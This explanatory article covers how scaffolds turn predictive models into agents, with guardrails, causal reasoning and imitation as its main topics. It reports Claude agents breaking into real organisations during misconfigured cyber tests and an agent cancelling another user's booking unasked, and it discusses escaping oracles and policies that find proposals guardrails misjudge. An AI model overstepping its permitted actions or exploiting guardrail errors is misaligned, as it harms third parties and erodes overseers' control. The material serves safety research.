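# Scaffolding a non-agentic predictive model into an agent, and constraining what it does

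## What predictors, agents and scaffolds are

A predictive model estimates how likely a statement is to be true, or which words are likely to come next in a text. Engineers can surround such a model with ordinary software that sends it questions and turns the answers into actions. The combined system may then behave like an agent, although the model still only predicts. Suppose a greenhouse owner has a model that estimates, for each setting of the watering valve, the probability that the tomatoes will wilt by evening. At first, a person has to read the estimates and set the valve. The owner then writes a short program to do this instead. Each morning it queries the model about a narrow and a wide setting and moves the valve to the one with the lower probability of wilting. Each evening it records the state of the plants. The system now keeps the tomatoes alive, though none of the model's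 parameters have changed. If the owner replaced "lower" with "higher" in one line of the program, the system would use the same model and predictions to kill the tomatoes.

AI safety researchers care about this arrangement because the goal is written in a line that anyone can read and change. They disagree about whether that remains true when the model is trained on much of the internet and the available actions include running code and sending email.

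### The parts and their names

A *predictor*, in the strict sense, only returns probabilities for statements or continuations. Large language models start out close to this. In the first stage of training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a *base model*. A text base model has been trained only to predict text. In the second stage, post-training, developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming.

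The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model that writes the prompts, keeps the memory, runs the tools and decides when to stop. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The term doesn't cover changes to the model's own parameters, which is why AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, excludes fine-tuning. The site also gives a shorter alternative definition of a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The greenhouse program is similar, except that its model handles valves rather than language.

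A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. The greenhouse program's policy is one line long, but policies can be much harder to read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, contrasts a chess program that searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once. The network's planning is implicit, and no line of code specifies its purpose.

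Two kinds of restriction can prevent a proposed action from being carried out. A *guardrail* estimates the harm an action or answer would do and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. For example, the greenhouse program might query the model for the chance that a wide valve setting would flood the floor, and leave the valve alone if that chance exceeds one per cent. A *hard limit* rules out an action without estimating its harm. If the program has no command for the pesticide line, even a badly mistaken prediction cannot cause it to release pesticide.

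The last term, *disposition*, means a tendency to behave in a certain way that comes from a model's training and appears across different scaffolds. It differs from ability, since a model may be able to do something and still tend not to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call such tendencies "propensities" and give the example of a model that could instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. They also argue that researchers cannot learn a model's propensities as an agent by describing a situation and asking what it would do. In one example, a questionnaire states outright that the model's parameters will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a file listing and a cheerful email about an upgrade,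 and would have to infer the rest of its situation. The two cases also differ in the available actions, the interactions with the environment and the system's internal processing. The paper's argument is partly a priori, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that how closely a model's answers match its behavior as an agent is still an open empirical question.

### Agency as a matter of degree

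In *The Scientist AI* (March 2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give an account of agency that suits these mixed systems. They work at LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, on a predictor whose training is meant to leave it without goals. In their account, agency depends on three things, and a system can have more or less of each.

*Affordances* are the actions a system can take. *Goal-directedness* means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning, which let a system choose its actions well. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, and Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one greatly reduces the danger.

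A weighing scale has almost no affordances, intelligence or goal-directedness, since it can only display a weight, learns nothing and favours no weight over another. A chess engine can act only on the board and its intelligence covers only chess, but it is fully goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing in every position. A text predictor may hold a great deal of knowledge, but its only action is to return probabilities, and according to Fornasiere and colleagues it is not goal-directed as a model of the text it learned from. They add that it can easily acquire goals through a scaffold, training on instructions or reinforcement learning. It can also behave like an agent by imitating the people who wrote the text, who pursue goals, so a prompt that sets up a goal tends to produce a continuation that pursues it.

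Their test for goal-directedness is stricter than it looks. A classifier trained on log likelihood, a score that depends only on the probability it gave to what happened, counts as neutral, but one whose training gives a certain class double weight does not. In the greenhouse, if a missed wilting is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, the model scores best by reporting 2*p*/(1 + *p*) when the true risk is *p*, so it reports a risk of 20 per cent as 33 per cent. The model makes no plans, but it is biased towards one answer, and by this standard the weighting of errors in training is enough to give it a preference.

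Affordances are harder to remove than the example of the scale suggests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a patient with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can do nothing. It also acknowledges that an AI system confined to an isolated computer retains some affordances through its human operators. A model that only returns numbers can do little by itself, but it affects the world to the extent that people choose to act on its answers.

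### Observing an event and bringing it about

The greenhouse program has a flaw that matters for everything built on predictors. Suppose the model learned from 200 days, half hot and half mild, when the owner worked the valve by hand and nobody recorded the weather. The owner usually opened the valve wide on hot days.

| | Valve wide | Valve narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 80 days, plants wilted on 24 | 20 days, plants wilted on 12 |
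| Mild days | 20 days, plants wilted on 1 | 80 days, plants wilted on 8 |
| All days | 100 days, plants wilted on 25 | 100 days, plants wilted on 20 |

A model that fits these records perfectly will predict a 25 per cent risk of wilting when the valve is wide and 20 per cent when it is narrow. These predictions are correct for days when somebody *observes* the valve in that position, because a wide valve is a sign of heat. They are wrong for deciding where to *set* the valve, because the extra water from a wide valve halves the risk in either kind of weather, from 60 to 30 per cent on hot days and from 10 to 5 per cent on mild ones.

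Statisticians write the second kind of question with a "do". P(wilt | wide) is the probability of wilting on seeing a wide valve, and P(wilt | do(wide)) is the probability on making it wide, whatever the weather. If the weather is the only thing that affected both the owner's choices and the plants, the second quantity comes from averaging over hot and mild days in equal parts:

P(wilt | do(wide)) = ½ × 30% + ½ × 5% = 17.5%

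P(wilt | do(narrow)) = ½ × 60% + ½ × 10% = 35%

Given the observed figures, the program would choose the narrow setting every morning and double the wilting. Its predictor was accurate about the records and its goal was right, but the program used a prediction of what accompanies an action as if it were a prediction of what the action causes.

With more capable predictors, the ambiguity extends to the predictions themselves, because publishing a forecast is also an act. An election forecast, for example, can shift votes. In a 2012 discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter noted that a program that recommends actions could be predicting several things: what follows if people carry out the action, what follows if the program outputs the recommendation, or what is probably true of a world in which people end up taking the action. LawZero's formal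 work handles this by treating the released prediction as an intervention. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the predictor can estimate what would happen if a given answer were released, but training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

### Oracles, tools and the demand for agents

The proposal to confine powerful AI to answering questions predates large language models. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only through its answers, and concluded that even this narrow system would be considerably challenging to control. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, illustrated the difficulty by assuming an oracle that gains the highest reward by escaping and can give at least one answer that would eventually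 get it out. They then looked for designs that would stay safe and useful regardless. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered this sort of oracle an agent in a box. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he proposed a "tool" modelled on Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best and leaves the driving to the user. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but a tool displays the result and an agent executes it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that agents will outcompete tools, because people want to reach their destination rather than just get good directions, and because a human who approves each step slows the system down. If the reviewer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, for example, no improvement to the algorithm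 can more than double the speed of the whole decision. Branwen also argues that agents will learn and infer better, because they can choose which data to examine and how long to compute.

Branwen's economic argument gives a reason to expect that people will turn tools into agents, though it leaves open whether tools are safer. The conversion is simple, since only the second step in Karnofsky's own description has to change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could misuse a non-agentic system by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back what happened, and repeating. Scaffolding a predictor on purpose, with restrictions, is an attempt to meet the demand for agents without training a model to pursue goals.

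### Why today's assistants are a poor stand-in

Commercial AI agents do not show whether that attempt works, because developers have trained the models inside them on rewards, so the models are not pure predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning from human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the raters, and that this adds to any human drives a model has picked up by imitating text. They call the result *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produced and nobody specified. Models have probably been moving further from pure prediction, too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from scaling up initial training alone. When such a model misbehaves in a scaffold, the cause may be the scaffold, the rewards, or the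 text it first learned from, and it is hard to tell which from experiments that use only finished assistants.

### Two separate questions

In the greenhouse, agency can plainly come from outside a model that has no goals of its own. For richer systems, some readers doubt that the line between model and agent means much. In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader pointed out that a model which only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, without any change to the model, as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. Another participant answered that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause a certain result, and so would change if people were going to respond differently. A truthful oracle gives the same answer whatever anyone plans to do with it. The greenhouse model passes that test, since its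 probabilities are the same under "lower" and "higher". The chess classifier is a less clear case than it appears, because labelling a move "good" already assumes that the player wants to win.

Whether limits imposed from outside hold depends on the whole system, so showing that the model itself is safe does not settle the question. A predictor with no goals can serve a scaffold whose owner has given it a ruinous goal, and a guardrail fails if its estimates of harm are poor. A model with bad dispositions can also do little damage if it can control only a valve with a limited opening. The safety argument made by Bengio and colleagues covers the predictor, but not the safety of agentic scaffolds built on it.

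## How a scaffold turns predictions into actions

The greenhouse program chooses between two valve settings once a day. An agent that repairs software has to choose among commands that nobody listed in advance, and each choice depends on the result of the previous command. Its scaffold therefore runs a loop in which it sends the model a text, treats part of the reply as an instruction, carries out that instruction, and adds the result to the text for the next round. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a system without a loop answers once and stops, and a model without tools can't perceive or change anything outside its own text.

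### One turn of the loop

Suppose an administrator asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to close a security flaw in a company's web server tonight. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such requests. The software first assembles a prompt containing general instructions for the model, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and, last, the administrator's request.

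The model then produces a continuation, which is either a message for the user or a tool request written in a fixed format. In this case, the request might name the shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer, and give a command that displays the server's version number.

That request is still only text, so the software has to parse the tool's name and arguments from it and then run the command. The result is called the *observation*. The software appends the request and the observation to the prompt and queries the model again, so the next prediction can depend on the version number. A single message from the user can set off hundreds of these rounds. When the prompt approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces it with a shorter summary.

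In Codex, the turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, such as a report that the patch is in place. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists other endings, most of which the software imposes: the user presses Stop, the run reaches a spending cap or a step limit (about 100 steps in Joshi's own program), or an unrecoverable error occurs. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", which is true only to the extent that the surrounding code works. When Joshi checked the program against 30 rules for such software, it met 11, failed 14 and was not tested on five. In one of the failures, it displayed and recorded a reply that had broken off partway as if it were complete. Joshi also warns of code paths that skip the step counter, so that the run never reaches its limit.

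The same loop can produce quite different agents. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source system that builds its main agent and all its subordinate agents from one piece of code. They differ in the settings they receive at the start, chiefly their instructions and their list of permitted tools. An agent in planning mode has only tools that read files, so it can examine the server's configuration but has no means of editing it. (Bui reserves the word "scaffolding" for this assembly stage and uses "harness" for the software that then runs the loop.)

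### What the software holds and what the model holds

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) divides a scaffolded agent into three parts. The *predictive core* is the learned model, which emits text such as plans, reasons and tool requests. The *orchestration layer* is the scaffold without its tools. The tools are the third part, and they carry out the actions. The "cut" is the boundary between the model and the software around it. The name alludes to Descartes's division of mind from body, but Sainburg and Weinreb use it to describe engineering and make no claim about minds.

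The software holds the list of tools, the permissions, the record of earlier steps, the number of retries left and the rule for stopping. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the software controls what the model sees and in what form observations return to it. The model holds the parameters, which stay fixed during the run and encode what it learned about language, software and how people go about tasks.

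In Codex, the model retains nothing between queries except what the software sends again. Bengio and colleagues similarly require that their predictor's output depend only on the current query. They regard this as further protection against any strategy that needs memory across queries. A scaffold that copies the history into every query restores much of the memory that this requirement removes, because the history is now part of the query.

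The model learns about the software's variables only through text, so a permission exists both as code that allows or blocks an action and as a sentence in the prompt, and the two may not match. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests run by outside parties. According to the models' instructions, the test machines had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations. The sentence in the prompt had no effect on the network connection and misled the models about where their commands would go.

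The scaffold usually passes the goal to the model as text too. In the greenhouse, the goal was the word "lower" in a line of code that compared two numbers. In the basic Codex loop, the goal is a sentence in the prompt, and it affects the outcome only by changing what the model is likely to write next. Some scaffolds add a verifier, such as a set of software tests, that checks whether the task is done instead of relying on the model's report. Without a verifier, no code compares the server's state with what the administrator asked for. Bui found that instructions given at the start lose their influence in long sessions, so OpenDev inserts reminders when the model is about to choose an action.

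According to Sainburg and Weinreb, the advantage of separating the model from the scaffold is that developers can log every step, withdraw a tool or limit the rate of actions without retraining anything. The drawback is that the system becomes sensitive to the scaffold's details. Changing how the prompt lays out the tools or memory can materially alter behaviour, even if the task means the same. A small software fix can also let the model use abilities it already had, which makes the effects of a change harder to predict.

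The cut also doesn't show how the model was trained, since a model trained on rewards can have the same interface as one trained only to predict text. Sainburg and Weinreb expect developers to move more of the control into the model by rewarding it for the results of long sequences of tool use. The model then learns to choose tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop, while the software around it may look much the same. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own, and this shift is partly a forecast. If they are right, it will become harder to tell from a diagram of the scaffold where decisions are made.

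### Imitation: what would a competent person do next?

The loop runs whatever the model writes, but it doesn't determine how a prediction comes to specify a useful action. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, writes a policy as π(*a* | *h*), the probability of each next action *a* after a history *h*. To get a policy from a predictor, someone has to ask it a question whose answer specifies an action. Three such questions are in use or under discussion, and they can lead to different actions even with the same predictor and evidence. Suppose the evidence consists of records from 1,000 nights on which engineers faced a flaw like the one in the web server.

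| What the engineers did | Nights | Flaw closed that night |
|---|---|---|
| Patched at once | 200 | 184 |
| Tested the patch on a copy first | 700 | 595 |
| Did nothing | 100 | 2 |

For simplicity, we also assume that the engineers' choices were unrelated to how hard the flaw was to fix. The success rates of 92, 85 and 2 per cent then measure the actions' effects, which the greenhouse records did not.

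The simplest question is what a competent engineer would do next. The policy is then the prediction itself:

π(*a* | *h*) = P(the engineer does *a* | *h*)

A scaffold that samples its action from this prediction will test on a copy on 70 per cent of nights, patch at once on 20 per cent and do nothing on 10 per cent. If it always takes the most likely action, it will test on a copy every night. The formula has no term for the goal, so the system pursues the goal only to the extent that the engineers in the records did.

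A scaffold can get many useful actions from a model that only predicts text because, as Sainburg and Weinreb put it, human texts are "already the products of control". Program code, manuals and repair logs preserve solutions and corrections that people found by trial and error, and a model that predicts such texts well can reproduce many of them without the trials. Codex-style agents work broadly this way. The scaffold writes a text that a sensible tool request is likely to follow, although later training has changed the probabilities the model assigns to continuations.

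A developer cannot easily rule out imitation by changing what the model predicts. The predictor planned for the Scientist AI assigns probabilities to statements. For example, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. Bengio and colleagues show how to recover an ordinary language model from such a predictor. For each possible next word, the predictor is given the statement that the text continues in some way beginning with that word, and the probability it assigns is the probability of that word coming next. They offer this as an argument that their design loses no predictive power in principle. Anyone with unrestricted access could therefore ask what command an expert would type next and run it. Fornasiere and colleagues would forbid public users from asking how agents would behave, which blocks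 imitation at the interface but leaves the ability in the model.

### Conditioning on success: what usually came before a good result?

A scaffold can bring the goal in by asking about successful cases only. Given that the flaw was closed by the end of the night, what had the engineer done? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(*a* | success) = P(success | *a*) × P(*a*) / P(success)

The records contain 781 successes. The engineers had tested on a copy in 595 of them (76 per cent), patched at once in 184 (24 per cent), and done nothing in two. Asking this question instead of imitating the engineers almost eliminates doing nothing. It still favours testing on a copy over patching at once, even though patching at once had a higher success rate, because the formula multiplies each action's success rate by how often the engineers chose it.

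With a language model, the scaffold can ask this question by presenting the text so far as the log of a successful repair and letting the model continue it. The system's behaviour then stays close to what people do. If nobody in the records ever tried an action, P(*a*) is zero and the system will not choose it, however effective it would be. This limits the system's ability, but it also excludes methods that no engineer would use. In ordinary records, where choices do depend on circumstances, the answer is also biased towards actions that people tended to choose in easy cases.

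*Math for AI safety* describes a related idea from one tradition in theoretical neuroscience, in which the goal is itself a prediction, written as a probability distribution over what will happen. Updating a belief and choosing an action are then two versions of the same calculation, and each minimises a quantity built from surprise. The agent is an "active predictor" that acts to bring about the futures its goal marks as likely. It still has a preference, because somebody has to supply the distribution that serves as the goal.

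### Scoring consequences: which action would work best?

The greenhouse program's scaffold instead takes a list of candidate actions, queries the predictor for P(goal | do(*a*)) for each one, and carries out the action with the highest probability, regardless of how often people choose it.

Bengio described this method in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, published in May 2026. He said one can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then build a policy from the answers. Wiblin remarked that critics had once objected to the plan because this made the predictor too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio agreed that he intends something like that conversion and hopes to carry the predictor's safety properties over to the agent. LawZero plans to develop this agent after the guardrail.

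In the case of the web server, the scaffold has three candidates and can put either of two goals to the predictor.

| Candidate action | P(the software flaw is closed tonight) | P(no interruption tonight) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Test on a copy first | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Do nothing | 0.02 | 0.97 |

If the goal is "the software flaw is closed tonight", the scaffold patches the server now. If the administrator changes the goal to "no interruption tonight", the scaffold does nothing, and the server stays open to attack. As in the greenhouse, the predictor's numbers are the same whichever goal the scaffold uses.

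Bengio's version of the question concerns the probability of getting both results at once. The table doesn't include that probability, which depends on how often the two kinds of failure coincide, but the figures in it do set limits. If the system patches now, the chance of getting both results is at most 0.80, because that is the chance of avoiding an interruption. If it tests on a copy first, the chance of both is at least 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80. Testing first therefore does at least as well as patching now, and better unless both chances are exactly 0.80, so this third goal selects the third action.

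The administrator might also be willing to trade one result against the other. Suppose the scaffold awards *w* points for closing the flaw and 1 − *w* points for avoiding an interruption, and picks the action with the highest expected score. It will do nothing if *w* is below about 0.02, patch now if *w* is above about 0.68, and test on a copy if *w* is in between. The goal is then a single number in the program that anyone can read, but they would also need the predictor's answers to know that 0.70 and 0.65 lead to different actions.

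The "do" matters more in a loop than in a single decision, because the predictor's input keeps including the system's own earlier outputs. If an experienced engineer deleted a folder, that is some evidence that a backup exists, but it is no evidence if the scaffold deleted the folder on a guess. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces this use of do() to work from 2021, which introduced it to stop a sequence model from treating its own outputs as evidence about the world. The 2026 paper also notes that, for a predictor's own reports, do() has no effect if someone simply gives the predictor a hypothetical report from outside, but matters once the predictor models the process that produced the report.

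Single commands are also hard to score because their effect can depend on later ones. Displaying the server's version number closes no flaw, so its score for tonight depends entirely on what the system does afterwards. The predictor must either forecast the scaffold's later choices or score whole plans. With ten possible commands at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, far too many to score one by one, so something has to suggest a short list.

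### Who proposes the candidates

In imitation, the predictor proposes actions by predicting what a person would do, and the scaffold either samples one or takes the most likely. Conditioning on success works the same way, except that the proposals are based on what people did in cases that ended well. Both methods draw on the behavior of people who had their own purposes, such as finishing early or protecting a reputation, and predicting that behavior accurately doesn't filter those purposes out.

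When the scaffold scores consequences, the candidate actions come from outside the predictor. A person can list them by hand, as the greenhouse owner did with the valve settings and an administrator could do with three ways of handling a patch. Open-ended work needs a program that can invent plans, which in practice means another language model. Lu and Bengio have the scaffold do this. It receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold may also consult an "untrusted agentic model".

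A proposer with goals of its own can steer such a system even if every score is correct, because the predictor can only score the candidates it receives. Suppose the scaffold is designed to close a flaw without causing an interruption, but the proposer leaves "test on a copy first" off the list. The scaffold then patches at once, with a 20 per cent chance of an interruption, when testing first would have reduced the chance to 5 per cent. A scaffold could reduce the danger by collecting candidates from several sources, or by having the predictor estimate how likely it is that a better option exists.

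Adding an action to the list of candidate actions can do as much harm as leaving one out. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News report in which an Australian user, fourth on the waiting list for a gym class, asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move them up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person in the queue, which put the user in third place. The user had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the reservation. This agent did not choose its actions by scoring them with a neutral predictor, but if it had, an honest predictor would have rated the cancellation highly because it was an effective way to move up the waiting list. The stated goal did not mention other people's places, and nobody writing out the candidates by hand would have thought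 to exclude the cancellation.

The proposer may also learn where the predictor is wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that if developers train a policy separately from the guardrail that checks it, a policy much more capable than the guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, just as jailbreaks can get past a chatbot's restrictions. He plans to use one neural network for both jobs and to train it so that the policy is not optimised where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. That would give the developer control over the proposer's training, unlike an approach that tolerates an untrusted proposer.

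### The generator and the estimator

Fornasiere and colleagues divide the Scientist AI into a *generator*, which produces hypotheses, arguments and lines of thought, and an *estimator*, which is the predictor. They want only the estimator to be strictly neutral. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because its effects depend on the estimator's approval. They compare this to results in the theory of computation in which a limited but reliable verifier makes good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

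The formal version shows why a bad generator need not spoil an answer. Bengio and colleagues call their generator the Explainer. For a given question, it suggests a few statements that might bear on the answer. The predictor then supplies all the probabilities, and the system averages over the possible combinations of true and false statements. Asked whether patching now would close the flaw tonight, the Explainer might suggest the statement "the patch fits this version of the server". Suppose the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.95, and gives the flaw a 0.96 chance of being closed if the statement is true and 0.16 if it is false. The answer is

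0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.92

If the Explainer suggests something useless, such as the colour of the server cabinet, the predictor should give 0.92 for every colour, and the average is again 0.92. A poor suggestion wastes effort but doesn't change the answer. This holds only if the predictor's probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability. A trained network's probabilities will not be perfectly consistent, so a generator could shift the result by choosing certain statements. The training objective is meant to penalise such inconsistencies.

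The Explainer, however, proposes explanations, while an agent needs proposed actions, and the comparison with provers and verifiers is weaker for actions. A valid proof is valid regardless of which other proofs the prover withheld, but the best action on a list may still be bad if the proposer left out better ones. A verifier can also check each step of a proof against fixed rules, whereas the estimator's 0.92 is a forecast, and the administrator will not learn until morning whether the flaw is closed. With the two roles separated, the proposer does not have to be honest, but it still has to supply good options. The estimator has to be accurate about the highest-scoring proposals, whose scores are the most likely to be inflated by error.

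## How capable an agent a scaffold can make from a predictor

Even a model that reproduces its training records perfectly can lead a scaffold to act badly, because the resulting agent differs from the people in the records. It may know less than they did when they chose, and it may follow up its first action better or worse than they did. Training a larger model on more of the same records would not remove the systematic errors these differences cause.

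### Guesses that count as evidence

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a model learns from records of people who knew which door to open. The records show which door each person opened and what was behind it, but leave out what the person knew. They always end with a prize. A model that imitates these people cannot tell where the prize is, so it opens each door half the time, as they did. Say it opens door 1. That choice is now part of the history behind its next prediction, and in the records everyone who opened door 1 found the prize. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true figure is 0.5:

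P(prize | door 1) = 1

P(prize | do(door 1)) = 0.5

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give this example with boxes instead of doors and a frog in the losing one. They call the error a self-delusion and correct it with the do() in the second line. A random choice by the system, unlike an informed person's choice, is not evidence about where the prize is, so only what the system observes afterwards should change its estimate.

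The error can grow over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player facing five levers, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the records pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose lever 1 is the best, and a model imitating the expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely from an ordinary lever as from the best one, so the model should divide the odds that lever 3 is the best, rather than lever 1, by three. But a model that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any other. Losing with lever 3 therefore doubles the model's odds that lever 3, rather than lever 1, is the best.

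In one of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of the rounds and won only five times. It spent most of the second run on another wrong lever, and found the best one in the third. When the calculation treated the model's pulls as interventions, the model was pulling the best lever almost every time by the end of all three runs.

Language models have a similar problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't determine who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training texts usually knew such things, so the model then predicts text as if the name were correct.

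Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew, so a scaffold has some control over the problem. For example, an agent that writes down a likely version number for the web server may go on to base a repair on that guess, but the scaffold can have it run a command to display the actual version instead.

Training can also remove the error if an expert is available. In the method that Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*, the model makes its own move and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's move a low probability, whatever move the model made. No number of recorded demonstrations can replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what the expert would do next, and another recording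 that starts with the model's move may come from a case with different hidden facts.

### Good moves with a bad record

Douglas and colleagues identified a related failure, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. A prediction about a move includes an assumption about who will make the later moves, and that assumption comes from the model's records. Suppose the records come from a board game with two openings, a sharp one that wins only if the player follows it up precisely and a safe one that is more forgiving.

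| | Share of players | Choose the sharp line | Win with the sharp line | Win with the safe line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1% | always | 95% | never play it |
| Novices | 99% | 20% of the time | 5% | 40% |

In 10,000 games, the experts play the sharp line 100 times and win 95. The novices play it 1,980 times and win 99. The model therefore predicts

P(win | sharp) = (95 + 99) / (100 + 1,980) ≈ 9%

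The safe line wins 40 per cent of the time, so a scaffold that picks the opening with the better predicted chance of winning will always choose the safe line, even if the model could supply expert moves after the sharp line and win 95 per cent of those games. Conditioning on success doesn't help much, since only about 6 per cent of the recorded wins began with the sharp line.

Treating the opening as an intervention lowers the estimate. If somebody made a randomly chosen player open with the sharp line, the chance of winning would be 1% × 95% + 99% × 5% = 5.9%, because the opening would no longer be evidence that the player is an expert. But the scaffold needs the probability of winning if this system opens with the sharp line and then chooses its later moves as it really will. To estimate that, the predictor has to model the scaffold that is querying it.

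Another solution is to score whole plans. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses three cards in turn. Three diamonds always win, a first card of hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the records come from players who chose at random, a first diamond led to a win only a quarter of the time, and a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two times in three. A scaffold that asks the model how likely three diamonds are to win gets a probability of 1 and plays them. This game has only eight plans to check, but a software agent has far too many, and a plan for a real task also has to say what to do after each possible observation.

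### Retraining on the system's own actions

Both errors arise because the records describe other people, so Douglas and colleagues study fixing them by adding records of the system itself. In the game with two doors, the system finds no prize in half of its own attempts at door 1, and a model retrained on those attempts learns to predict a 0.5 probability that the prize is there. The method doesn't require an expert, but it does require real outcomes from games in which the prize's position doesn't depend on the system's choice.

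In the board game, the system plays many games, keeps those it won, retrains on them and repeats. The figures below are calculated on the assumption that, after choosing an opening, the system plays the rest of the game like a randomly chosen winner from the previous round who used the same opening. About half of the original sharp wins came from experts, so the system already plays about half of its first sharp games at expert level.

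| | Chooses the sharp line | Wins with the sharp line | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the records | 21% | 9% | 34% |
| System before retraining, conditioned on winning | 6% | 49% | 41% |
| After retraining once | 7% | 90% | 44% |
| After retraining twice | 15% | 95% | 48% |
| After retraining three times | 29% | 95% | 56% |
| After retraining five times | 69% | 95% | 78% |

A scaffold that scores consequences would switch sooner, because it would rate the sharp line at 49 per cent and the safe line at 40 per cent as soon as its predictor had learned from the system's first games.

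Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on optimal play in any game with a fixed length and a finite number of positions and moves, as long as the original model gives every move some chance. In a game that lasts a single move, a move's probability after *k* rounds is proportional to its original probability multiplied by its success rate to the power *k*. The model therefore ends up choosing the best move almost every time, even if that move was very rare at first, but the probability of a move that nobody ever tried stays at zero. The proof also assumes that the model learns perfectly from each round.

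Douglas and colleagues experimented with small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In the first experiment, the model had to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one at a time. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five were random, but the experts in the training data knew all 15. The model learned from them that the lock opens once somebody has flipped the last switches, which is true only of people who know the code. The researchers measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. Retraining the model on its own attempts improved its forecasts far more than its play. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero means no delusion, while the share of games in which the model found the right code rose from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model that learned from random play instead of expert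 demonstrations succeeded in 0.05 per cent of games.

The second experiment used a *Decision Transformer*, a model trained on game records that include each game's result. A scaffold can therefore prompt it for winning moves by entering a win as the result before the game starts. Douglas and colleagues trained the model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and tested it against an opponent that moved at random, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

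| | Average score going first | Average score going second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining once on its own games | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After retraining twice | 0.83 | 0.68 |

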